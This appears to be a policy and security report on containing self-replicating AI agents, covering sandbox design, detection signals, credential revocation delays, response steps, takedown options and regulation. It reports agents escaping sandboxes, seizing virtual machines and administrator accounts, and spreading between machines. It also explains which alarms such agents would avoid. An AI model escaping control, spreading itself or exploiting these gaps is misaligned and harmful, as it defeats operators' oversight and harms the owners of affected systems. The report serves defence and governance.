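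The Toronto sandbox faced an easier test than OpenAI's. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 and attacked applications and operating systems, not the hypervisor. The researchers acknowledge that, because they needed Windows machines and GPUs, their hypervisor exposed more code to attack than the minimal ones cloud companies use. They also found a small gap in one filtering rule afterwards. The principle of keeping controls out of the agent's reach looks sound, but the experiment can't show whether this setup would contain a much stronger model.

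OpenAI's plan after its incident applies the same principle to a research organisation, where many kinds of work have to continue. The plan allows for an agent taking over its container, a supporting service or a whole machine. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set in the surrounding cluster. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, and the only exception is a cache for specific tasks. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI is adding controls to keep a compromised service from changing them. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, which addresses the fault that let them out in July.

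OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes, the supporting services and the settings, and it wants this testing to become continuous. That seems wise, since settings change every week and a yearly inspection would miss most of the changes. But the August report describes much of the work as still under way, so the design is not yet proven.

### What would justify trusting a sandbox?

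A vendor's description of its isolation layer is weak evidence because it doesn't show how a particular customer has set it up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards to use a hardened sandbox by default. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model, and the key for that connection is stored elsewhere. Partners should verify this setup before every evaluation.

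Partners should also have the model try to escape the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is much better evidence than a checklist because it tests the sandbox against the agent it has to hold. Anthropic also says partners should confirm that each task has a solution and write boundaries as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

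The number of test attempts an operator needs depends on how many agents will run afterwards. If 300 attempts produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, so an operator who then ran 1,000 agents might see ten escapes. On 9 July, two of the tens of thousands of agents in that round of OpenAI's tests took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes. If the total was 20,000, the rate was 1 in 10,000, and a trial with 1,000 agents would have had roughly a 90% chance of finding nothing. Large operators therefore need evidence about what happens after a layer fails. They can get some by giving a test agent full control of its virtual machine and checking whether the network rules still hold.

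Evidence that a sandbox holds also goes out of date as models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as they became more capable. An operator can download a stronger open-weight model in an afternoon and run it in a sandbox that was only tested against last year's models.

The retailer's nightly job can come close to full isolation. It needs only one storage service and a model server, both of which can be inside the company's own network, so it can run without internet access. The operator can require a person to read the summaries before they reach the public website. The isolation is never quite complete, because somebody will still act on what the agent writes.

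An agent that repairs outages can't work under those conditions. It has to read logs from many systems, look up error messages, install fixes and send instructions to the cloud provider, all of which require connections outside its sandbox. A virtual machine around the agent's harness protects the computer the harness runs on, but does very little to protect the cloud account. In the account, the agent is limited by its permissions and by how long it takes somebody to notice that it has misused them.

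## Would a spreading agent be noticed, and could it be shut down?

An agent in a cloud account has to send the provider a request to start a machine or create a user, and the provider can log every request. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on how much of the account's ordinary work looks the same. Air and colleagues list four signals that a self-replicating agent would produce: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model servers and network scanning. An agent with administrator rights would probably produce two earlier signals by creating identities and starting machines that the account doesn't normally use.

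| Signal | Ordinary work that also causes it | Where it would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| A new user, key or role | A new employee or a new service | An account where only two people create identities |
| A machine in an unusual region or of an unusual type | An engineer hunting for GPUs that are in stock | An account that does no GPU work |
| A transfer of tens of gigabytes | Backups, datasets, model downloads | A machine that normally sends a few megabytes |
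| Heavy GPU load at night | Training runs | A GPU that nobody has booked |
| A new model server | A developer trying out a model | A machine that hosts a website |
| Network scanning | Security staff looking for weaknesses | A machine that normally contacts two others |

A company that does machine learning will see most of what the middle column lists every week. Suppose it starts 500 GPU machines a day and an alert wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff would get five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year, while looking for an event that may never have happened there. The retailer with the nightly sales job has a much easier task, because it has no reason to start a GPU machine and a single launch justifies waking someone.

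Looking for a particular file name or command wouldn't help much, because Palisade's agents moved the weights with several standard tools, or downloaded them, and set up each copy with different folders and start-up scripts. A copy made up only of text files would be even harder to spot, but it has to contact a model provider. The security company Elastic offers a rule that records such connections, but recommends it for learning what is normal on a machine, not as an alarm by itself.

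Elastic used public accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face to match each stage to its detection rules. It suggests concentrating on results that matter whatever tool produced them, such as a data-processing program opening a command shell, a program collecting credentials, or a credential suddenly appearing at a new address. It also advises customers to keep these alarms on for approved agents, which is sensible because the agent an operator has to worry about is usually one it approved. Elastic sells the product and matched its rules to the attack afterward, though it doesn't claim complete coverage. An agent that already has administrator rights would set off fewer of these alarms because it doesn't need to steal credentials.

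The Hugging Face agents repeated actions that had already worked, followed skilled moves with meaningless commands, and left encryption keys unsecured. Elastic treats such odd habits as useful context for an investigator, but not as grounds for blocking anything. Better models will probably show fewer of them.

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts found a connection between several alerts, none of which revealed the attack on its own. The agents had moved through the company's clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

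Detecting a spreading agent helps only if someone acts on the alert. In June, OpenAI's staff traced the scanning of their research network to their own agents and let the run continue. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts, calls the failure to add monitoring after that "nothing short of negligence". IANS recommends deciding in advance which behaviour counts as an incident, including scanning and unauthorised use of credentials, and how staff will isolate the agent. The person on call at OpenAI had to make that judgement during a test in which hacking was the assigned task, so a written rule might well have changed the outcome.

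### Logs the agent can't edit

An account administrator can normally switch off logging or delete old logs. An operator therefore has to send the logs to a separate account where the agent has no rights, and block deletions there for a fixed period. The receiving account can also raise an alarm if the logs stop arriving. The operator should also send the harness's record of what the model wrote to that account, because the provider's log shows that the agent created a user but not why.

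Operators often keep logs for too short a time. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and warns that the common 90-day limit leaves companies unable to see how some intruders got in. One family of spying software had stayed in victims' systems for nearly 400 days. Investigators would need the oldest log entries to trace a spreading agent's copies back to the original.

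IANS adds that companies should compare logs across separate runs. One agent writing an odd file to a shared server looks like a nuisance, but by comparing logs a company might see fifty agents read that file and then write their own, which would resemble the message board that OpenAI's staff failed to take seriously.

### The response, in order

Once somebody concludes that an agent is spreading, the order of the response matters, because an agent with a working identity can undo a good deal of it. If responders start by deleting its machines, it can start new ones. A reasonable sequence would be:

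1. Freeze the agent's identity with a denial from the company's central account, which an administrator inside the agent's account can't remove.
2. End its live sessions as well as disabling its keys.
3. Stop its machines, after turning off any automatic scaling that would replace them.
4. Close egress from every machine that the agent might have reached.
5. Preserve evidence by copying disks and logs to an account that the agent could never enter.
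6. Replace every secret that the agent could read, including those it doesn't seem to have used.
7. Find everything it created, in every region and every connected account.
8. Rebuild the affected machines from clean copies.
9. Verify the result by trying the old credentials and watching for the same signals before restarting any agent.

Stopping a machine generally keeps its disk but loses the contents of its memory, which may include the agent's latest instructions. Investigators would want those contents, so a team that can cut a machine off from the network within seconds might leave it running a little longer. Most teams should probably stop the machine and accept the loss if the agent is still copying itself. They shouldn't delete the machine, since that can destroy the disk too.

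Shutting an agent down quickly can also disrupt the business. According to Google Cloud, the usual way to replace a credential is to create a new one, deliver it to every service that needs it, and then revoke the old one. This avoids an outage, but an active agent would keep its access in the meantime. Freezing the identity first is safer, but it immediately stops every program that shares that identity. An operator whose agent shares an identity with the online shop may therefore wait an hour before freezing it.

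Responders are most likely to miss something in the seventh step. Google Cloud tells customers to search for every request the compromised identity made, including those it made while acting as another identity, and to look for new keys, new users and new login keys for machines. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts. In July, people had skipped the last step, so agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted its tests.

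Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines instead of repairing them, and began replacing many more secrets than it knew the agents had taken. This takes more work, but the alternative is to prove that the agents never read a given secret, and the lack of a log entry doesn't prove that.

### Why a disabled key can leave a session running

Many programs use a long-lived key only to obtain a temporary credential, which they then attach to their requests. If somebody disables the key, the program can't obtain another temporary credential, but the one it holds may continue to work until it expires.

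Google Cloud issues temporary tokens to software identities. These tokens don't depend on the key that produced them and can't be revoked. They last up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer allows it. To stop an agent that holds one, a responder has to disable or delete the identity or apply a deny policy to it. A deny policy keeps the identity in place for investigators to examine. Google warns customers not to re-enable a disabled identity until the old token has expired, because the token would start working again.

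A responder cannot cancel a temporary AWS credential before it expires, which can take from 15 minutes to 36 hours, but can make it useless by denying all permissions to the identity it belongs to. This usually takes effect within a few minutes, because AWS checks permissions at every request. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that credentials "cannot be revoked" once issued, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that customers can revoke them, but both describe this same mechanism. Sessions for a role last an hour by default and up to 12 hours, according to AWS's security blog, which suggests cutting them off with organisation-wide policies as well as those in the account.

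AWS offers a button that ends a role's active sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button denies access to any session started before someone presses it, or within about 30 seconds afterward. An agent that can still take on the role can start a new session a minute later, and the denial won't apply. The button also doesn't affect long-term keys. Everyone else who was using the role loses access too, and may lose unsaved work.

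AWS warns that deleting the role's permissions isn't enough if a storage bucket's own policy gives the agent access, so that bucket needs an explicit denial too. The root user is harder to contain, because nobody can change its permissions or those of temporary credentials it created in certain ways.

Microsoft has tried to close this window by having its identity system signal other services to stop accepting a credential. It aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes. It had first tried making credentials expire sooner, but this made its services less reliable without removing the risk. The faster method applies much more narrowly to software identities, the kind an agent would use. For these, it covers only Microsoft Graph, an interface that handles things like users, email and files, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload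 identities (preview)*. That limit still applied in September, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), and other credentials ran for their normal 60 to 90 minutes. A request to start a virtual machine doesn't go through Graph, so the fast cut-off wouldn't stop an agent from starting one.

These delays matter because copying is quick. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per replication, so an agent would have time for one or two more attempts in an overlooked one-hour session, and 12 to 24 in a 12-hour session.

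### How soon must defenders remove each copy?

A population of copies dies out if each copy produces, on average, fewer than one new copy before somebody removes it. That average is the number of attempts a copy makes multiplied by its chance of success at each. At a 19% success rate, five attempts produce 0.95 new copies and six produce 1.14, so defenders have to remove a typical copy within five attempts. If each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, they have 2.5 to 5 hours.

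| Success per attempt | Which test it comes from | Most attempts before removal | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Qwen3.5-122B on the second machine | 11 | 5.5 to 11 hours |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B on the first machine | 5 | 2.5 to 5 hours |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine | 2 | 1 to 2 hours |
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen3.5-122B | 1 | 30 to 60 minutes |

The table is only illustrative. It assumes that a copy always has another target as weak as those in Palisade's tests, tries one target at a time, and spends as long on a failed attempt as on a successful one. In the last row, the copies themselves were Qwen models, so they would have spread at Qwen's rate, not 81%. The row shows what defenders would face once an open-weight model becomes as good at this as Opus 4.6 was in February.

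If each copy produces an average of 0.95 others, just under the limit of one, the population eventually dies out, but one agent still leads to about 20 copies in total, counting the original. If defenders remove each copy after two attempts to spread instead of five, the average falls to 0.38 and the total to between one and two.

The limit applies to the average copy, so a few copies that escape notice can undo an otherwise fast response. Suppose 19% of attempts to spread succeed and defenders catch nine in ten copies after a single attempt. The tenth copy can then make about 43 attempts, over one to two days, before the average reaches one new copy per existing copy. Even a team that quickly removes every copy it can see therefore has to find the remaining ones by the end of the next day.

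Companies rarely detect intruders that quickly. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days between break-in and detection, from an older Mandiant report. Kutscher puts the median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false identities. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and in the rest they first heard about the break-in from someone else.

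If targets were unlimited, a copy that made an attempt every 30 to 60 minutes would make 336 to 672 attempts in 14 days. At a 19% success rate, it would produce 64 to 128 new copies, each with its own 14 days. In practice it would produce far fewer, because the copies would run out of vulnerable machines with GPUs. With detection this slow, that shortage would be the main limit on the agent's spread. At the same success rate, a copy that finds no more than five suitable machines will produce fewer than one new copy on average, however long it survives.

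Mandiant's figures may also overstate how long an AI agent would go unnoticed. They come from intrusions serious enough to bring in outside investigators, and many of the intruders were people trying to avoid detection. An agent that scans a network and fills GPUs is much easier to notice. Hugging Face locked its attackers out about two days after they first ran commands on its machines, which is far less than 14 days but many times longer than 2.5 to 5 hours.

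To meet limits like these at night, an operator would have to let software freeze the agent without waiting for a person. If the retailer's nightly agent tries to create a user at 2:10 on a Sunday morning, an automatic rule can freeze it, and a false alarm would only delay the sales summary. If the retailer waits until staff arrive at eight, the agent will have had time for five to eleven attempts. Freezing an agent while it repairs an outage could prolong the outage, so its operator might freeze it automatically only for actions the job never requires, such as creating an administrator.

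The die-out condition matters less inside the operator's own account, because the quota caps the number of copies and the owner can stop all of them. Once a copy is running outside that account, the quota no longer caps the total and the owner can no longer stop every copy.

### Copies on other people's machines

An operator may not know where an outside copy is running. Defenders have dealt with this problem for decades when fighting worms and botnets (networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely).

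| Program | How defenders stopped it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from November 2008 | From early 2009, a group of companies took over the web addresses through which it received orders | Nearly a million infected machines six years later |
| Gameover Zeus, June 2014 | Police and security firms took control of a network with no central server | A new version within six weeks |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | A researcher registered a web address that made the program stop, within hours of the outbreak | Machines already damaged, and later versions without the weakness |
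| Emotet, January 2021 | Police in eight countries seized its servers, then used its own update system to delete it that April | A rebuilt network by November |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | The FBI redirected about 700,000 machines to its own servers and removed the program | New attacks by December |

Defenders have often stopped a large network of infected computers in days or even hours once they were ready to act, though preparing the operation could take months or years. They have been much worse at eliminating the threat permanently. In some cases the criminals were still free and built another network, while Conficker stayed on computers whose owners never cleaned them.

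Nearly all these operations relied on something that many copies shared, such as a server, a list of web addresses or an update system. Copies of an agent that each carry their own weights might share nothing. Air and colleagues conclude that once such an agent is replicating outside the infrastructure where it started, "there is no single off switch". Gameover Zeus is the most encouraging precedent, because defenders took control of it even though its machines passed orders to one another. But they did so by exploiting the way those machines communicated, and an agent that needs no orders can avoid this by not communicating.

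Copies of an agent that survive a takedown could also be more dangerous than the remnants of a worm like Conficker. Computers still infected with Conficker in 2015 were no longer getting orders, because its creators had abandoned it. A missed copy of an agent would still have its instructions and a model to carry them out, so it could start spreading again.

The best argument that a spreading agent would be noticed is that it needs expensive hardware. Conficker could hide on an office PC for years because it used almost none of the PC's computing power. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B takes up two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and whoever is paying for them will probably notice the loss. A thousand copies would need $120,000 to $192,000 of GPU rental a day. If the agents paid for this themselves, investigators could trace the rentals, and if they stole it, the owners would have reason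 to complain. The GPUs alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which is easy to overlook when spread over hundreds of buildings, but the need for power does keep the population from growing without limit.

Smaller models weaken this argument, because they can run on a good home computer whose owner may not check its GPU load for months. The cheap television boxes in Anthropic's study would be even harder to trace, but they are too slow to be much of a threat.

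Defenders also have AI, as Hugging Face's investigation showed, and they can legally rent as many GPUs as they can afford, while the copies have to find or steal theirs. But in June and July OpenAI had some of the best models in the world and plenty of GPUs, and it still responded slowly because people didn't understand the alerts, a problem that more computing power alone wouldn't have fixed.

Defenders also need to know whose agents they are dealing with before they can remove copies on outside machines. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Hugging Face also did not know whose agents were responsible when it reported the attack to law enforcement in July.

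### The last resorts

In the most extreme case, copies of the agent have spread around the world and threaten the survival of governments or of large numbers of people. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, none of which looks reliable.

One way to shut down an agent that had spread widely would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics below. Each sufficiently strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may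 well offer similar protection. The pulses would be more likely to destroy the power grid, which people need to survive, than the computers in those data centres. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it is hard to do completely. Vermeer considers three routes:

- Persuade or force nearly all the largest network companies to stop directing traffic. Most of them are probably outside the United States.
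- Shut down the root servers of the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American, so this is more practical. But many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an agent could use the numbers directly.
- Disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these and over 600 undersea cables, active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though not all of it.

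A shutdown would also leave every existing copy running. It would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to coordinate, but people would have to find them without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and power companies would struggle to operate.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", could multiply and use up the computing power it needs, while others could find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet. They would have to break into computers and spread, so they might become a second problem. Restrictions that kept them under control could also make them too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Their main advantage would be hardware, because defenders could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to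 use whatever computers it could get.

Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential, and that countries which plan together beforehand would have better options than any of these. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because the study covers a threat that has already spread worldwide, but says they would probably be better whenever people can identify the targets. At least with current models, identifiable targets seem much more likely than worldwide spread. If a few hundred copies were running on rented GPUs, the companies that own the machines could switch them off in an afternoon if someone told them which machines were involved.

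## What can cloud providers, model hosts and governments do?

A cloud provider can switch off any machine it rents out, so it has more power over a spreading agent than any other outsider, at least while the copies run on rented hardware. It can see who pays for an account, which machines the account starts and how much traffic they send. It generally doesn't look inside its customers' machines, and most customers would object if it did. From outside, a model server that an agent started without permission looks much like one that an engineer started on purpose, so a provider is more likely to learn of the agent from a victim's complaint or a burst of network scanning than from any sign of the model itself.

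Providers also restrict new customers, for example by giving them a GPU quota of zero. This hinders a copy of the agent that opens its own account, but does much less to stop one with administrator credentials for an established company's account, which may already have a large quota and a years-long payment history.

Suspending an account stops every machine in it, including the owner's website and databases, so a provider has good reason to call the customer first. Suspension also doesn't affect machines at other companies. Palisade's chain of four machines ran on hardware from three small GPU providers, and no single provider could have stopped the whole chain. They would have had to quickly tell each other which addresses their machines had contacted, because the agent needed less than an hour to make each copy.

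### How much do identity checks help?

In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass "know your customer" checks, in which a company verifies its customers' identities. There is little newer test evidence, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that light checks are no longer much of an obstacle. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Mythos 5 opened a PyPI account although it had no money for a phone number. An agent might still fail a strict check, because producing a passport that matches a live face is far harder than getting past a phone check.

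Agents can also use an account that has already passed an identity check. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they ran programs in a Modal customer's container. An agent with an administrator credential already has access to such an account, so an identity check would hinder it only if it tried to leave and rent machines for itself.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not yet finalised, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025.

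Even a finished rule would leave large gaps. It would cover only foreign customers, so providers would not have to check an American company's account. Its AI provisions cover training large models, but a spreading agent only has to run a model that somebody else has trained. A copy needs only one lax seller, and some smaller GPU sellers ask for little more than an email address and a payment. Those outside the United States that don't resell American services could carry on as before.

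In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The episode shows that even a leading company was badly prepared to check identities, and that a government can quickly shut off a hosted model. A similar order to Moonshot AI would have had no effect on copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people had already downloaded.

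American export controls may improve identity checks as a side effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing congressional interest in restricting remote access to advanced chips, and the American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that export controls have expanded to cover remote cloud services. Providers have to know more about their customers to enforce such limits. But the controls are meant to keep computing power from foreign rivals, and an agent misusing an American customer's account wouldn't be a foreign customer.

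### What a model host can take back

Hugging Face and similar sites can test a model before listing it, ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, or take it down. They can see which accounts download the files, but not what anybody does with them afterwards. It would be impractical to test every uploaded model for the ability to replicate itself, because anyone can upload one and many are small variations on existing models. Testing only releases near the frontier seems feasible, since there are far fewer.

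However, hosts can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them publicly online, and Meta's removal requests didn't retrieve the copies people had made. If Hugging Face removed Kimi K3.1 Pro, people who hadn't downloaded it would have to look for it elsewhere, and everyone else could keep using it.

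Removing a model from hosting sites would hinder an agent that downloads its weights, but in most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent copied them directly from the first machine. Companies that run open models for paying customers have more control, because they can cut off a copy of the agent that uses their service to run its model.

### Chips and networks

Chipmakers know who buys processors by the thousand, but usually not who is using one of them a year later. They can add features that report a chip's location, which might help find smuggled hardware. Preventing a chip from running a specific model would be much harder, because the chip only does arithmetic. A list of forbidden files would be easy to get around, since somebody can alter a model's weights slightly without changing its behaviour much.

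Internet providers can see which addresses a customer's machines contact and how much data they send. They can disconnect an infected machine or block an address that many copies use, but they can't delete the program or read encrypted traffic. They would matter most if small models spread to household devices, which no cloud provider controls. Frontier models are easier to watch because, as Nolan explains, some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and models of that size have to run in data centres.

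Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. If somebody noticed the infection while it was still on a few hundred TV boxes, network operators would have several weeks to organise a response.

### Why did companies drop their replication thresholds?

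In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests and faster work on safeguards. The company said it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that these abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't call for the stricter safeguards.

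Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, has no threshold for replication, as Air and colleagues reported. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for opportunities for high-stakes sabotage and one for automated research. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. The threshold changes the company announced in its August *Risk Report* (2026) concern AI research and novel weapons, so a replication threshold doesn't seem to have returned.

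The sabotage threshold still addresses part of this concern. It covers models with extensive access to sensitive systems and some capacity to act secretly, which partly describes an agent with administrator rights over a company's cloud account. But the threshold also requires that the sabotage could substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, and most unauthorised copies would fall far short of that.

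OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which Air and colleagues cite. OpenAI closely tracks risks that meet several criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe. The research category is for areas that don't meet all these criteria but still need work.

Both decisions date from a time when models usually failed at replication. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 installed working copies of another model in 81% of Palisade's runs. A company can reasonably argue that this ability isn't catastrophic by itself, and the more serious dangers may well come from what the copies do. Still, neither company's thresholds now commit it to stricter safeguards when one of its models becomes able to spread.

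Developers of open-weight models have made fewer detailed commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. Moonshot AI removed security-related data before training K3.1 Pro, but that doesn't commit it to do the same with its next model.

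Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations show why open release is hard to fit into these frameworks. For the gravest weapons risks, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that attackers wouldn't gain much even if they stole or modified a model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't meet this standard with better security, so it would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody could restore it cheaply by retraining, which it can't promise with current methods.

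### What does the law require?

Lawmakers wrote the main AI laws for companies that develop models or sell services based on them. As of December 2026, a company that downloads a model and gives it a cloud credential mostly falls outside these laws, as the table shows.

| Rules | Main duties | Open models | Someone running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Free of some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk | Mostly not covered, unless they retrain the model heavily or put it to a use that the Act treats as high-risk |
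| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must publish a safety framework | No general exemption | Not covered, unless they are a frontier developer themselves |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies that offer AI services to the public answer for the content, and some must pass a security assessment | No general exemption for public services | Covered only if they offer the model to the public in mainland China |
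| US federal bills (proposals only) | Mostly tests or approval before a developer releases a model | Depends on the bill | Mostly not covered |

The EU's AI Act deals with replication most directly. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" as a possible systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control as a risk they should assess. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese developer. The Act still applies to a Chinese company that makes its model available in Europe, though fining a company with no European business would be difficult.

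The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but this threshold may miss some of the models that can copy themselves most easily. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model like the one in Palisade's chain on that much text would take about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, a little over half the threshold. The European Commission can individually designate a model below the threshold, but somebody would first have to make the case for it.

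SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The law treats a model evading its developer's or user's control as a possible route to catastrophe, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that ran up a $30,000 bill on someone else's account would fall far short of that.

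General security law often covers operators that AI law leaves out. China's Cybersecurity Law requires organisations that run networks to protect them and keep logs for at least six months, whether or not an AI model is involved. In the United States, prosecutors can charge a person who tells an agent to break into a stranger's computer, as they could if the person had used any other tool. Their options are much less clear if the operator only asked the agent to keep a website running and it broke in without being told to, because the main hacking offences depend on what a person intended.

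Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to federal testing, including for loss of control. A law like this could prevent the release of a dangerous model but would do little about the operators of models already in circulation.

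The Trump administration has been acting without new legislation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes its framework as a de facto licensing system. The administration hasn't published the framework, so which models it covers is unclear. A January 2025 export rule from the previous administration would have controlled some closed weights but excluded published ones. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

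### Restrict the weights or harden the systems?

The best argument for restricting the most capable weights is that nobody can undo their release. Suppose a future model can break into well-defended machines and install itself there. A handful of developers could prevent the problem by not publishing that model. If it came out, millions of organisations would have to fix their systems, and many wouldn't. The Conficker worm exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had already published a fix, and it was still on nearly a million machines six years later. It is also much easier to check whether a few companies are following a rule than whether every computer owner is.

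Supporters of hardening can reply that the models in Palisade's and Fudan's tests are already public, and no new rule would remove them. Hardening also protects against human criminals and against closed models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face in July. A restriction based on dangerous hacking ability could easily miss the skills that matter inside a cloud account, because starting a server and installing software are ordinary tasks.

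Another weakness of American restrictions would be that the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier when Moonshot released it in July. It also describes a commercial strategy of giving the weights away and selling the services around them, so Chinese companies have reasons to keep releasing them.

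Their government could still stop them. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, then for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them, though some observers thought the first remark settled the matter. Webster's reading seems safer, since China's generative AI regulation has given development and security equal emphasis since 2023. A restriction that both countries adopted would be far more useful than an American one, though it would still need a way to deal with developers in other countries.

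Anthropic makes a similar point about companies in its policy. It stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what competitors did, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It would prefer that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers and that countries harmonise their standards.

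Restrictions would also have drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would defeat much of the purpose of open access. It also argues that the controls would slow American innovation and do little about misuse at home, and recommends judging models one by one. American courts might also object to restrictions on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

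Much of the industry opposes early limits on open-weight models. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed a July letter arguing that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar request to lawmakers in December, citing lower costs among the benefits. Some of these companies have a financial interest, including Microsoft, which hosts the July letter and rents out the hardware that runs such models.

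But restrictions would also benefit the developers of closed models, which would face fewer cheap competitors. Anthropic sells closed models and has published some of the starkest warnings about small open ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it nonetheless joined Nvidia in opposing such bans in July. Its opposition therefore carries some weight, though a company can oppose a blanket ban and still want limits on particular models.

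Hardening can also reduce openness, though people discuss this less. If every GPU seller required a passport, some students, small laboratories and people with good reasons to hide from their own governments would lose access to hardware. Large cloud companies could afford the checks more easily than their smaller competitors. A threshold would help, such as strict checks only for customers who rent many GPUs at once, but a copy of a small model could stay below it because it needs only one GPU.

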